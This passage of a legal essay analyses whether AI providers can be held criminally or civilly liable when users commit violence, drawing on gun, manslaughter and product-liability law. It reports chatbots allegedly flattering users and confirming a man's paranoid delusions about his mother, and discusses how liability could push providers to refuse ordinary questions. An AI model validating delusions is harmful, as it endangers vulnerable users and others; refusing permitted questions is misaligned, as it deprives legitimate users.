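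Uthmeier has also described a case of this second kind, telling reporters that people should be held accountable if they knew that such dangerous behaviour "might take place" and still let the business operate for profit. That would be a much lower bar than Florida law sets. The statute covers conduct likely to kill or seriously injure, whereas almost any large company knows that someone might misuse its product.

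Legal experts interviewed by the news agency AFP for *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* considered negligence and recklessness the most plausible charges. According to A&E Crime + Investigation's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Crimes Their Users Commit?* (2026), Eugene Volokh, an emeritus law professor at UCLA, can also imagine a prosecution for gross negligence, but considers criminal punishment very unlikely and expects most prosecutors to be reluctant.

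### What would count as gross

An internal warning that managers disregarded would be the best evidence of gross negligence. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) cites a recent New Mexico verdict against Meta. Jurors in that civil case heard that the company had received repeated warnings about specific failures in its child-safety systems, had kept the design choices that caused them, and had misrepresented its safety to the public. Ramsden and Loring believe that Florida's prosecutors are looking for a similar pattern at OpenAI.

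But managers can overrule a warning without ignoring it. If OpenAI's leaders read the Tumbler Ridge file, applied their usual threshold and honestly concluded that an attack was not imminent, they made a terrible misjudgment, but many jurors would find only ordinary negligence. The case would change considerably if prosecutors proved the disputed allegation that public-relations officials overruled the safety team, because the company would then have weighed its image against people's lives.

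A prosecutor could also point to a company's decision to release a model without safeguards it knew were necessary. The estate of Suzanne Adams, the Connecticut woman whose son killed her, alleges that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market over its safety team's objections. A company with hundreds of millions of users might be almost certain that some conversation will contribute to a death, even though the chance that any particular conversation will do so is tiny. The parents' trials never raised the question of whether likely injury to an unidentified person is enough for gross negligence.

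The PG&E plea suggests that a company can be convicted of gross negligence. But knowing that some people will die using a product is not enough for a conviction, since carmakers know that people will die in their cars every year and selling cars is not manslaughter. The prosecutor would therefore need to identify a particular safeguard that the company left out, and show that the company knew about it, could have added it at reasonable cost, and had good reason to think it would prevent serious harm.

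Falling short of what competitors do is weaker evidence on its own, because it usually proves only ordinary negligence. To find gross negligence, a jury would want to see a wide gap, or a manager who knew about the gap and accepted it. PG&E had also failed to follow state regulations, according to the grand jury, but no statute specified when OpenAI had to report a user's threats. Prosecutors would therefore have to rely on the practice of a young industry whose standards change every few months.

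A provider that tested its model, filtered requests and suspended dangerous users has a good defence to a charge of gross negligence, because it spent money on precautions and acted on the results. Even if the precautions failed, it did not willfully disregard the danger. On this view, banning the Tumbler Ridge account was at worst an inadequate response.

The prosecution would reply that precautions excuse a defendant only if they address the danger he knew about. James Crumbley kept two other guns in a safe, but that did not secure the pistol he had just bought for his son. Closing an account similarly does little about a user who may be planning to shoot people, and a company that judged her dangerous enough to ban had reason to know it. A prosecutor could also use the filters as evidence that the company understood the risk.

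That last argument would worry careful companies, because it makes their safety work evidence against them. The rest of the reply is sound, but it depends on how dangerous the user looked at the time. On the facts made public so far, the ban probably keeps OpenAI's conduct short of gross negligence. That assessment would change if an email emerged in which a manager agreed that an attack was likely and still refused to call the police.

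### What a conviction could achieve

A company cannot go to prison, and the fines for manslaughter can be small. PG&E paid the maximum of $3.5 million, a little over $40,000 for each death, plus $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation, KPBS reported. Florida normally caps the fine for a second-degree felony at $10,000, although a court can impose up to double the offender's gain or the victim's financial loss. Fines for crimes other than homicide can be much larger. The opioid maker Purdue Pharma was given more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties in April 2026, AFP reported.

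In 1999 Florida charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with 110 counts of third-degree murder and 110 of manslaughter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contractor Charged in Death of 110 on Valujet* (1999). SabreTech had improperly packed oxygen generators that contributed to a fire on a ValuJet flight in 1996, killing everyone on board. Prosecutors dropped all 220 charges in 2001 in return for SabreTech pleading no contest to a hazardous-materials charge and its parent company giving $500,000 to charity. SabreTech had gone out of business by then, and the prosecutor, Gary Winston, said there was "little to be gained" from a trial that could end only in a fine nobody would pay, according to News On 6's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001).

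OpenAI is still in business, so a conviction could have more effect. The law professor Matthew Tokson told AFP that even a modest sentence could badly damage a company's reputation. A conviction after trial can also help victims in civil suits, because the company usually cannot dispute the jury's findings again.

Probation may be more useful than any of this, since it lets a judge supervise how a company works. After the San Bruno convictions, Judge William Alsup ordered PG&E to improve its inspections and its records of the condition of its towers. But in April 2020, while PG&E was still on probation, he wrote that its wildfires had killed at least 108 people in three years. He added conditions because the earlier ones had not worked. A judge supervising an AI company could order independent testing or a review of banned accounts, but would need a lot of technical help. Uthmeier seems to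 find the existing penalties inadequate. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he wants legislation that would add heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors.

OpenAI would object that it had no fair notice that its conduct was a crime. Courts take this objection seriously. A federal appeals court overturned eight of SabreTech's nine federal convictions because, News On 6 reported, the law the company had violated was not in force when the plane crashed. The company received a $500,000 fine and three years' probation on the remaining count, according to *SabreTech Fined $500,000 in ValuJet Crash Resentencing* (2002). OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the attorney general would have little need for new criminal penalties if the existing ones already applied.

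But manslaughter by negligence is an old crime, and legislatures have never listed every way of committing it. The Crumbleys were the first parents to face such a charge over a mass school shooting, and they were convicted anyway. Fair notice is therefore a good objection to punishing a company for answering an ordinary question about a student union, but a poor one if the company's own staff had said that somebody was likely to be killed.

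Another objection is that prosecutions would make companies too cautious. A provider facing manslaughter charges might refuse every question about guns, including those from hunters and novelists. Sheppard raises the possibility that prosecutions would slow American developers and help less ethical rivals abroad. Lawyers may also advise staff to stop writing warnings down if an employee's warning becomes the main exhibit at a trial. The prosecution of PG&E offers some reassurance, since its employees' failure to record the worn hook was part of the case against the company. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecution.

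### Charging a person instead

Some of these problems disappear if the defendant is an executive, who can go to prison. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of an offence without taking part in it or knowing about it. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975), about a supermarket chain that stored food in a rat-infested warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the chain's president because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An officer has a defence if he can show he was powerless to prevent the violation.

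The doctrine would not support a manslaughter charge. Courts have applied it mainly to statutes that protect public health and safety, such as those on food and drugs, and Park's punishment was a $250 fine. A legislature could write such an offence for AI, and Krook proposes strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. Until one does, to convict an executive of manslaughter, a prosecutor has to prove that executive's own gross negligence, as Michigan's prosecutors did with each Crumbley.

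Individual responsibility is harder to prove in a large company. Butte County's prosecutors considered charging individuals at PG&E but decided that they lacked the evidence. In their report, they blamed the company's habit of making decisions "by committee", which left almost nobody individually responsible. The Crumbleys made their decision together, in a meeting where both had seen the drawing and both knew about the pistol. At an AI company, one person may read the user's messages, a second may recommend calling the police, and a third, who has seen only a summary, may decide against it.

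The third person is the most likely defendant, and the case would depend on what the summary said. But even a manager who had read everything would have no legal duty to control the killer, as the parents did. A prosecutor would have to base the charge on something else, such as a decision to keep serving a user the manager knew was dangerous. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's leaders chose to end the user's access.

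## Suing the provider as a supplier or a manufacturer

A prosecutor has to prove that a company or one of its executives grossly neglected a danger. Victims who sue for money have much less to prove. They can argue that the provider should not have kept supplying a dangerous user, which is close to what the parents did wrong. They can also argue that the AI system was badly designed for everyone, in which case what the provider knew about the user matters much less.

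### Negligent entrustment

Negligent entrustment is civil liability for giving a dangerous thing to someone the giver knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Courts often take the details from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. In outline, the victim has to prove that:

1. The defendant supplied a thing to someone, or let him use a thing that the defendant controlled.
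2. The defendant knew, or had reason to know, that this person was likely to use it in a way that endangered others.
3. The person did use it in that way.
4. That use injured the victim.

A sale can count as entrustment. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a man who was very drunk. He used it to shoot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed. Nothing suggested that the clerk knew about her or about any plan, but the clerk could see that the customer was too drunk to have a gun. Entrustment therefore requires less than Judge Riordan's reasoning in the Crumbley case, which depended on evidence that the boy was thinking about shooting someone. *Kitchen* is also relevant to the Florida State suits, because a federal court there would normally apply Florida negligence law.

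If a provider keeps serving a user it has flagged, the first element seems easy to prove, because a hosted provider controls the system throughout and supplies it again with every reply. But the older cases involve physical things such as cars and guns, and a judge might refuse to treat access to a website as something a company entrusts.

The second element depends on what happened to the flag. If an employee read the conversation, thought the user was dangerous and left the account open, the provider plainly had reason to know. The question is harder if no one read the flag. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, dealt with a similar problem in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by investors who had lost money after clicking on fraudulent Facebook advertisements. Meta said that only software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg replied that using software was "Meta's decision" and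 that the company could not claim ignorance. Goldman (2026) complains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something.

The complaint is fair, but the question matters less when the plaintiff only has to show what the company should have known. A company that builds a filter to find dangerous users can reasonably be expected to review what the filter flags. But most flags are false, as in the earlier invented example, so an unread flag gives the provider little reason to think that this user is likely to hurt someone.

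The Tumbler Ridge facts fit entrustment less well than they first appear to. OpenAI stopped supplying the shooter when it banned her, so the claim would have to rest on her second account. OPB reported that the company says it did not know about that account.

*Doe v. OpenAI* is a better fit. A woman filed the suit in San Francisco in April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, and one of her claims is negligent entrustment. She says he used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to other people. Freiberger's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had previously suspended his account over weapons and then reversed the suspension. If so, the company knowingly readmitted a user it had already identified as a possible danger. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about the situation. The woman sued the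 next day, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May. Because this was an emergency order, it did not settle whether the entrustment claim is sound.

In *Doe*, the chatbot's output was the instrument of the harassment. In a shooting, the instrument is a gun, so a court may doubt that the gunman "used" a chatbot to injure anyone. Doe's difficulty is with the fourth element. The Restatement's rule concerns physical harm, and Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law requires people to avoid causing emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. A stalking victim who has suffered fear and humiliation, but no physical injury, may therefore have a weaker claim than a shooting victim, even with stronger evidence that the chatbot was used to cause the harm.

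A supplier is normally not liable for entrustment just because it knows that some customers are dangerous, but it can be if it targets a group that is unfit to have the product. In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), Michigan's Supreme Court let a jury decide whether companies were negligent to market slingshots directly to children, after one child injured another's eye. ChatGPT's adult users are not a group unfit to use it, but a company that promoted an uninhibited companion chatbot to twelve-year-olds might face a greater risk of liability under *Moning*.

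### Defective design and failure to warn

A design claim is about the product, so the plaintiff can win even if the maker had never heard of the person who misused it. In most states she has to show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable danger with a reasonable alternative design, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this "risk-utility test", which the Third Restatement adopted in 1998, is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

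California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. A plaintiff there can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or, if she shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. These rules could help the Tumbler Ridge families if the court applies California law to deaths in Canada.

Design claims suit some of the violence cases much better than others. If ChatGPT told a man that his mother was spying on him, plaintiffs could easily describe a safer design, a model that does not confirm paranoid beliefs. They could cite any rival model of the time that behaved this way as proof that the design was feasible. A design claim is weaker if the chatbot told a student when the student union was busy, because few people would call a chatbot better designed for refusing to answer that question.

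The suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, the Connecticut man who killed his mother, are of the more promising kind. One in federal court claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also handled *Bouck*, refused to dismiss or pause it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling was about overlap with related state cases, so it is little indication of who will win.

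Ramakrishnan thinks such cases should be easier to prove. When a model's behaviour is plainly wrong, such as agreeing with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting against him, he thinks a court should let jurors infer negligence from the behaviour alone, because the developer must either have missed a serious risk or knowingly released the model despite it. Plaintiffs could then get to a jury without an expensive search through the company's records. The proposal would not help the Florida plaintiffs with the question about the student union, because a model that answers such a question has not malfunctioned.

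Failure-to-warn claims are weaker when the victim is someone other than the user. A manufacturer has to warn people about dangers that are not obvious, and a warning might help a parent decide whether to let a child use a chatbot. But in a murder case, the person who reads the warning is usually the murderer. A notice that ChatGPT sometimes agrees with delusions would have protected Soelberg's mother only if she, or someone else who could intervene, had seen it.

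Warnings can also help the company. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit over false statements that ChatGPT had generated about a man. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court reasoned that the chatbot's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would take its output as fact, and that OpenAI was not negligent because it had worked extensively to reduce such errors. The reasoning about disclaimers does not apply to a murder victim who never saw them, but any provider that can document its safeguards could use the reasoning about negligence.

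Product liability also leaves gaps. Ramakrishnan notes that it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it wouldn't cover a stolen model or many open-weight releases. It also wouldn't cover a provider that carelessly gives a dangerous but well-designed model to the wrong person. Ordinary negligence covers all three cases.

### Which safeguards a provider owes

Negligence and the risk-utility test both need a way to decide which precautions a company should have taken. Judge Learned Hand proposed one in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. He wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

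Suppose a provider is considering two safeguards against users who plan to kill. The first locks an account when a filter finds signs of a planned attack, and keeps it locked until an employee has read the conversation. The second, added to the first, refuses every question about guns, crowds or the layout of public buildings. The figures below are invented, except for $13 million per death, which is roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

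| Per year | Account lock | Added blanket refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running it | $5 million | $1 million |
| Loss to innocent users | $2 million (50,000 lockouts at $40) | $15 million (30 million refusals at 50 cents) |
| Total burden (B) | $7 million | $16 million |
| Expected deaths prevented | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss avoided (P × L) | $10.4 million | $2.6 million |
| Does the provider owe it? | Yes | No |

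In the second case, the outcome depends on whether the court counts the benefits that legitimate users lose. The refusals cost the company $1 million to run and save $2.6 million, so a court that looked only at the company's own costs would require them. But a legitimate user, such as a hunter, loses 50 cents when the chatbot won't answer a question, and over 30 million questions those losses total $15 million.

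Whether the lawyers present the safeguards together or separately also matters. Combined, they cost $23 million and save $13 million, so a defence lawyer who persuaded the jury to judge them as a whole could make the account lock look unreasonable too. A plaintiff should argue only about the cheapest safeguard that would have prevented her injury.

The account lock is worth its cost only if it prevents more than about one death every two years. Nobody has a good estimate of how many killings chatbots contribute to, let alone how many a lock would stop. The case against James Crumbley did not depend on such an estimate, because a gun lock was so easy to fit that he had a duty to fit one even if the chance of a shooting was tiny.

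Judges usually tell jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and rarely ask them to do this arithmetic. In a young industry, that instruction may produce unpredictable verdicts. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the accepted practices of their profession. Developers could then be held liable for doing something that everybody in the field considers unacceptable, but not for following a respectable minority approach. This would be more predictable, but it would let the industry set its own standard, and victims would struggle to win if the whole industry were careless.

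### The gun industry's immunity

Colin Gray and the Crumbleys went to prison over guns whose makers and sellers have much stronger legal protection than the parents did. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005 after a wave of suits by American cities, bars most civil claims against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse of their products, but it does not prevent prosecutions. The Act does little for parents, who don't make or sell guns, although a related provision protects a handgun's owner from most civil suits if he had locked it and someone took it without permission.

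The Act has several exceptions. One allows suits over defective designs, but it is nearly useless to shooting victims because the Act treats a criminal's deliberate shot as the sole proximate cause of the injury. Another lets victims sue a seller for negligent entrustment if the seller knew, or reasonably should have known, that the buyer was likely to use the gun dangerously.

A Missouri case shows what that exception covers. In 2012 Janet Delana telephoned a gun shop and asked the staff not to sell a gun to her daughter, who was severely mentally ill, and gave them her daughter's name. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and within hours she had killed her father with it. Missouri's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the Act blocked Delana's ordinary negligence claim but not her claim for negligent entrustment. By contrast, Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected an entrustment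 claim in 2019 by families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School. They had sued the companies that made and sold the rifle, but could not show that any of them had reason to distrust its own immediate customer. (The court let the families proceed on a different claim, about how the rifle was advertised.)

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, decided in June 2025, the US Supreme Court interpreted another exception, which allows a suit if a gun company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, or helped someone else break one. Mexico argued that American manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels by continuing to sell guns through dealers they knew supplied traffickers. The court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. At most, they had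 been indifferent to what some dealers did, and a company does not aid a crime merely by selling a lawful product on the open market while knowing that some buyers will misuse it.

An AI provider that knows only that some of its many users are violent resembles the manufacturers that Mexico sued. A provider whose staff have read a user's plans and keep serving him resembles the Missouri gun shop, which knew the customer's name and sold her a pistol anyway. A hosted provider can be in both positions at once, with different users. An open-weight provider is nearly always in the manufacturer's position.

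Unlike gun makers, AI companies do not appear to be protected by a federal statute like the 2005 Act, though some legislators have proposed protections for them. *Smith & Wesson* is about aiding and abetting, so it weakens Florida's theory that ChatGPT was an accomplice far more than a negligence claim. But judges can protect an industry without a statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. They expect states to disagree about AI developers in the same way.

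Even if Congress gave AI providers the gun industry's immunity word for word, a victim could still sue a company that knowingly kept supplying a dangerous user, which is the conduct closest to what the parents did.

### Defences special to AI

#### The claim that a chatbot is not a product

The leading case on this and on free speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to a companion chatbot on the app Character.AI. The case concerns suicide rather than misuse, but the company raised defences that any provider could use. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* recounts that Judge Anne Conway ruled on May 21, 2025 that the app was a product. She limited this to defects in the app itself, not the ideas its chatbots expressed. A missing age check would qualify under her approach,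 but it is less clear that a single encouraging reply would.

OpenAI's filings in California call ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review says that this label will decide the matter if the court accepts it. It would defeat the product claims, but a company that provides a service can still be negligent. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, but his main authority is a 1984 tax case about programs delivered on punch cards, which offers little guidance on chatbots. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved the question.

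Choi mentions a more substantial reason to doubt that AI is a product. Teams of people keep managing it after release, whereas a toaster is finished when it leaves the factory. But a provider that relies on this argument also admits that its staff look after the system every day, which makes it easier to claim that they should have noticed a problem and fixed it.

#### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content, which is why people usually cannot sue Facebook over a user's post. It does not protect a company that created the content, even in part. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet ruled on whether the law covers AI-generated content.

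Judge Seeborg's decisions of March 24, 2026 answered much of this question. In *Bouck*, the investors said that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the text and images in the fraudulent ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim, because Meta had created the wording, even though the scammers had inspired it. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit about similar ads, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread what the scammers wrote.

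A chatbot's replies are more like the text in *Bouck*, because the user supplies a prompt and the company's model writes the answer. Goldman reads *Bouck* as covering new text but perhaps not text that a model copies word for word from elsewhere. If so, a student union's opening hours copied from a web page might have more protection than a plan tailored to the user.

Some lawyers still think Section 230 can apply. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a 2024 decision holding that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate content. But a company that uses AI to decide which posts to remove is still moderating other people's posts, so *Ryan* does not contradict *Bouck*.

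Another part of *Bouck* may be more valuable to shooting victims. Meta argued that it had no special relationship with the investors and so no duty to protect them from criminals. Seeborg answered that the relationship was unnecessary, because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its platforms. The Michigan judge in *Ross v Glaser* said much the same about the father who handed his son a gun. By this reasoning, a provider whose model helped with an attack could not defend itself by claiming to be a bystander.

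The *Bouck* investors ultimately lost when Seeborg dismissed their suit in June. Their argument that Meta had helped write the ads made the case one about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a federal securities law bars most state-law claims of that kind. Securities law would not bar a shooting victim's claims, but the argument that defeats Section 230 could also weaken her case. If OpenAI wrote the words, it can more easily claim constitutional protection as a speaker.

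#### The First Amendment

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars tort liability against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). It also relied on its users' right to receive that speech. According to the National Law Review, Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on the mother's case, says the output lacks the human intention that expression requires, and that Conway drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett expressed a similar doubt.

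This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before any appeals court could review it. A higher court might well disagree, because people choose how a model will talk when they train it, and users read its answers much as they read a book.

A First Amendment defence has limits even if a chatbot's output is speech. In *Rice v. Paladin*, the defence failed because the publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals. The case is therefore most useful to a plaintiff who can show that staff knew what a user was planning. According to Law360, the widow in the Florida State litigation says the dispute is about OpenAI's conduct.

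That description is most convincing for entrustment. A plaintiff who says that OpenAI should have closed an account is objecting to whom the company served, regardless of what the model wrote. But a court order to close an account raises its own free-speech problem. Freiberger reports that Judge Kahn issued the order in the stalking case without a First Amendment analysis, and the man who lost his access was not a party to the suit.

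### Who should pay for misuse

A standard economic analysis of a school shooting starts with Ronald Coase's idea that if people can bargain easily, it makes little difference whom the law holds liable, because they will share the cost by contract. If gun shops had to pay for shootings, they could require each buyer to carry insurance, and insurers would charge dangerous buyers more or turn them away. Buyers would have the same reason to insure themselves if they were liable instead.

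The bargain fails when the person who does the damage cannot pay for it. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. Most school shooters own very little, and one who steals a gun will not buy insurance. The analysis therefore puts liability on the party in the chain most able to pay, which is usually the largest company. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI* similarly concludes that gun makers or sellers should cover the damages that a shooter cannot, and extends the idea to AI.

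When applied to AI, the argument often depends on the size of the losses. On this view, users should be liable if misuse mostly causes small losses, since they can pay for them and are best able to avoid them, but the provider should be liable if misuse could cause enormous losses that only it can pay for. By this measure, a single killing is a large loss, because most gunmen could never pay the damages and a large AI company easily could. Even the provider, though, would be unable to pay for a true catastrophe.

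This approach puts small companies at a disadvantage, because they are less able to absorb a large judgment. A provider also cannot price the risk as an insurer would, because it knows so little about most of its users. It would have to refuse more requests or charge everyone slightly more, and an open-weight provider that gives its model away has nobody to charge.

Ramakrishnan objects that providers would pay for all the harm from misuse but receive only part of the benefit of proper use. He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns enough from it to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Most of the value of those lessons goes to honest students and their employers. If the provider had to pay for every theft, it would have a reason to make the model worse at teaching. A chatbot's maker might also stop it from explaining safe doses of a medicine if the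 maker had to pay whenever someone used the answer to cause harm. In the invented example of the two safeguards, innocent users lose $15 million in benefits, and hardly any of that loss appears in the company's accounts.

One reply is that governments should subsidise the benefits and still make providers pay for the harm, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also argues against blocking state liability rules while the technology is young. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular request. A provider with a large government grant would still save money by refusing to explain the medicine. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and no agency could set the right amount for every kind of question.

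Ramakrishnan nevertheless rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. He wants them to be liable only when they are careless about the risk of misuse, and he wants judges to dismiss weak claims early. He points out that courts already do this for ordinary shops, and that a car dealer, for example, need not check whether a customer has a driving licence.

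Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would go much further and make AI companies pay for all physical injuries from the use of their systems, whether or not the companies were at fault. He argues that companies can prevent the harm at the lowest cost and that the threat of liability does little to make consumers more careful. This argument is persuasive when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian but weaker for deliberate misuse, because a murderer is not a careless consumer and the provider may have had no inexpensive way to stop him. Negligence seems the better rule for misuse, mainly because it lets a court distinguish a provider that ignored a file it had reviewed from one that answered an ordinary question.

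Ball has more basic doubts about tort law. He fears that lawsuits could end the long period in which American software grew quickly because its makers were hard to sue. He also complains that tort cases are like a casino, in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums. For commercial uses of AI agents, he suggests contracts negotiated by AI systems for each side, with terms that depend on the risk. The AI company would give a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Companies that took part would be immune from tort claims.

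A reader commented under the essay that the hardest disputes involve someone who never signed a contract. This is a serious objection in misuse cases, where the victim is someone other than the user. Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, who died at Florida State, could not negotiate with OpenAI over what ChatGPT might tell another person. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties. But then two companies, or a company and a user who later commits murder, would set the compensation for a stranger's death, and neither would have much reason to set it high.

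Ball also offers a compromise that would suit misuse cases better. A standards body would publish best practices for safety, and companies that followed them would be protected from negligence suits. A company could still choose its own methods, but it would not have that protection. Victims would lose some claims they might have won, but they would have a much simpler case against a provider that had ignored the standard.

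## Safe-storage laws as a model for AI legislation

Ball's compromise would protect AI companies that follow published safety practices. About half of American states already have a similar arrangement for gun owners. Owners who lock up a gun in one of the ways the law lists cannot be charged under that law, while those who leave a gun out can be charged even if they had no reason to expect a shooting.

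In the Crumbley trials, jurors had to decide after the deaths how careful the parents should have been, and prosecutors had to prove that the parents had known of a danger. A safe-storage law specifies the required care in advance, usually a locked container or a lock on the gun. The prosecutor then has to show only that the owner did not use one and, in most states, that a child was likely to reach the gun or did reach it. The owner need not have foreseen a particular crime. This makes these laws an attractive model for regulating AI providers, which rarely know which of their users are dangerous. *Potential Applicability of Using Parental Accountability to Address Juvenile Gun Violence*, an article published before Colin Gray's trial, calls storage laws "a more viable alternative" to prosecuting parents for their children's crimes.

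### Four versions of the duty

Everytown's *Which states have secure storage, also known as child access prevention, laws?* counts 26 states with such a law. Giffords, which like Everytown campaigns for stricter gun laws, also counts 26. Broader definitions give counts as high as 35. Michigan is on Everytown's list but Georgia is not, so a Georgia prosecutor with another case like Gray's would still have no storage offence to charge.

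The laws differ mainly in how much has to go wrong before they hold the owner responsible. Everytown counts six states where the duty applies whenever a gun is out of its owner's control, seven where it applies when a child may or is likely to get the gun, and 13 where it applies only after a child has it. But a duty can begin before the punishment does. Connecticut's owners must always lock up their guns, but Giffords explains that they commit no crime until someone takes an unlocked gun and hurts or kills a person with it.

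| State | When the owner breaks the law or faces a penalty | What the owner must have known | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A gun at home is neither locked up nor under an authorised person's control | Nothing about any child | Gun in a secure safe or state-certified device | Fines; a misdemeanour from the third violation |
| Illinois | A minor, or an at-risk or prohibited person, is likely to get the gun | Knew or should have known this | Gun in a locked container | Civil fine of up to $500, rising to $10,000 if that person injures someone or uses the gun in a crime |
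| Texas | A child under 17 gets a loaded gun | Criminal negligence about the child's access | Supervised hunting or sport; lawful defence | Misdemeanour, more serious if the child fires and kills or badly injures someone |
| Michigan | A minor gets an unsecured gun and carries it in public, handles it recklessly near others, or fires it and hurts someone | Knew or should have known that a minor was likely to be on the premises | Farm work, target practice and supervised use, among others | From 93 days in jail to 15 years in prison, depending on the harm |

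Michigan passed its safe-storage law in response to the Oxford shooting, and it took effect in February 2024. The Michigan Legislature's *Firearm; safe storage requirements; penalties if minor obtains firearm* lets owners store a gun either in a locked box or unloaded with a locking device that stops anyone unauthorised from firing it. California's and Illinois's safe-storage rules both date from January 2026.

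Under Michigan's safe-storage law, a gun owner faces up to 15 years in prison if a child kills someone with an unsecured gun, the same maximum as for involuntary manslaughter. A prosecutor could seek that sentence for a parent in James Crumbley's position while proving much less. A case against a parent in Jennifer Crumbley's position would be less straightforward, because the statute covers the person who stores the gun or leaves it unattended.

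Texas Penal Code's *Making a Firearm Accessible to a Child* requires criminal negligence, which in Texas means a gross failure to notice a serious risk. That resembles the gross negligence in a manslaughter case, but the risk here is that a child will get the gun, not that the child will kill someone. The law applies only to children under 17. The youth accused of the Santa Fe school shooting was 17, so his parents could not have committed this offence. Two Texas legislators later tried to toughen the law. Collier, in *H.B. No. 4341*, proposed making the offence a felony if the child kills or seriously injures someone, and Moody, in *H.B. No. 693*, proposed raising the age limit. The limit in the Texas Penal Code (2025) is still 17.

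### Effects on killings, suicides and accidents

In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth edition of its review of gun-policy research, which draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that child-access laws have the strongest and most consistent supporting evidence of any policy in the review. RAND gives its highest grade, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people.

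The grade describes RAND's confidence that the laws help, not how much they help. Individual studies disagree widely about the amount.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest study of homicide. It used death records from all 50 states between 1979 and 2019 to estimate how a state's firearm homicide rate changed in the five years after it passed a law, adjusting for 28 other characteristics such as gun ownership and violent crime. Firearm homicides were about 9% lower after a child-access law, with a plausible range from 17% lower to no change and an estimated 97% probability of some reduction.

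That estimate covers victims and killers of all ages. Minors commit only a small share of gun homicides, so a 9% drop is surprisingly large for a law about children's access to guns. Locked guns are harder to steal, which might explain part of the drop. States that passed these laws may also have changed in ways the researchers could not measure.

Schell and colleagues found a drop of only 2% in firearm suicides, with an 80% probability of some reduction. A small effect across all ages is expected, because most people who shoot themselves own the gun and have the key. The laws should matter more for teenagers, and an earlier study by Kivisto and colleagues found 13% fewer firearm suicides among adolescents in states with such laws.

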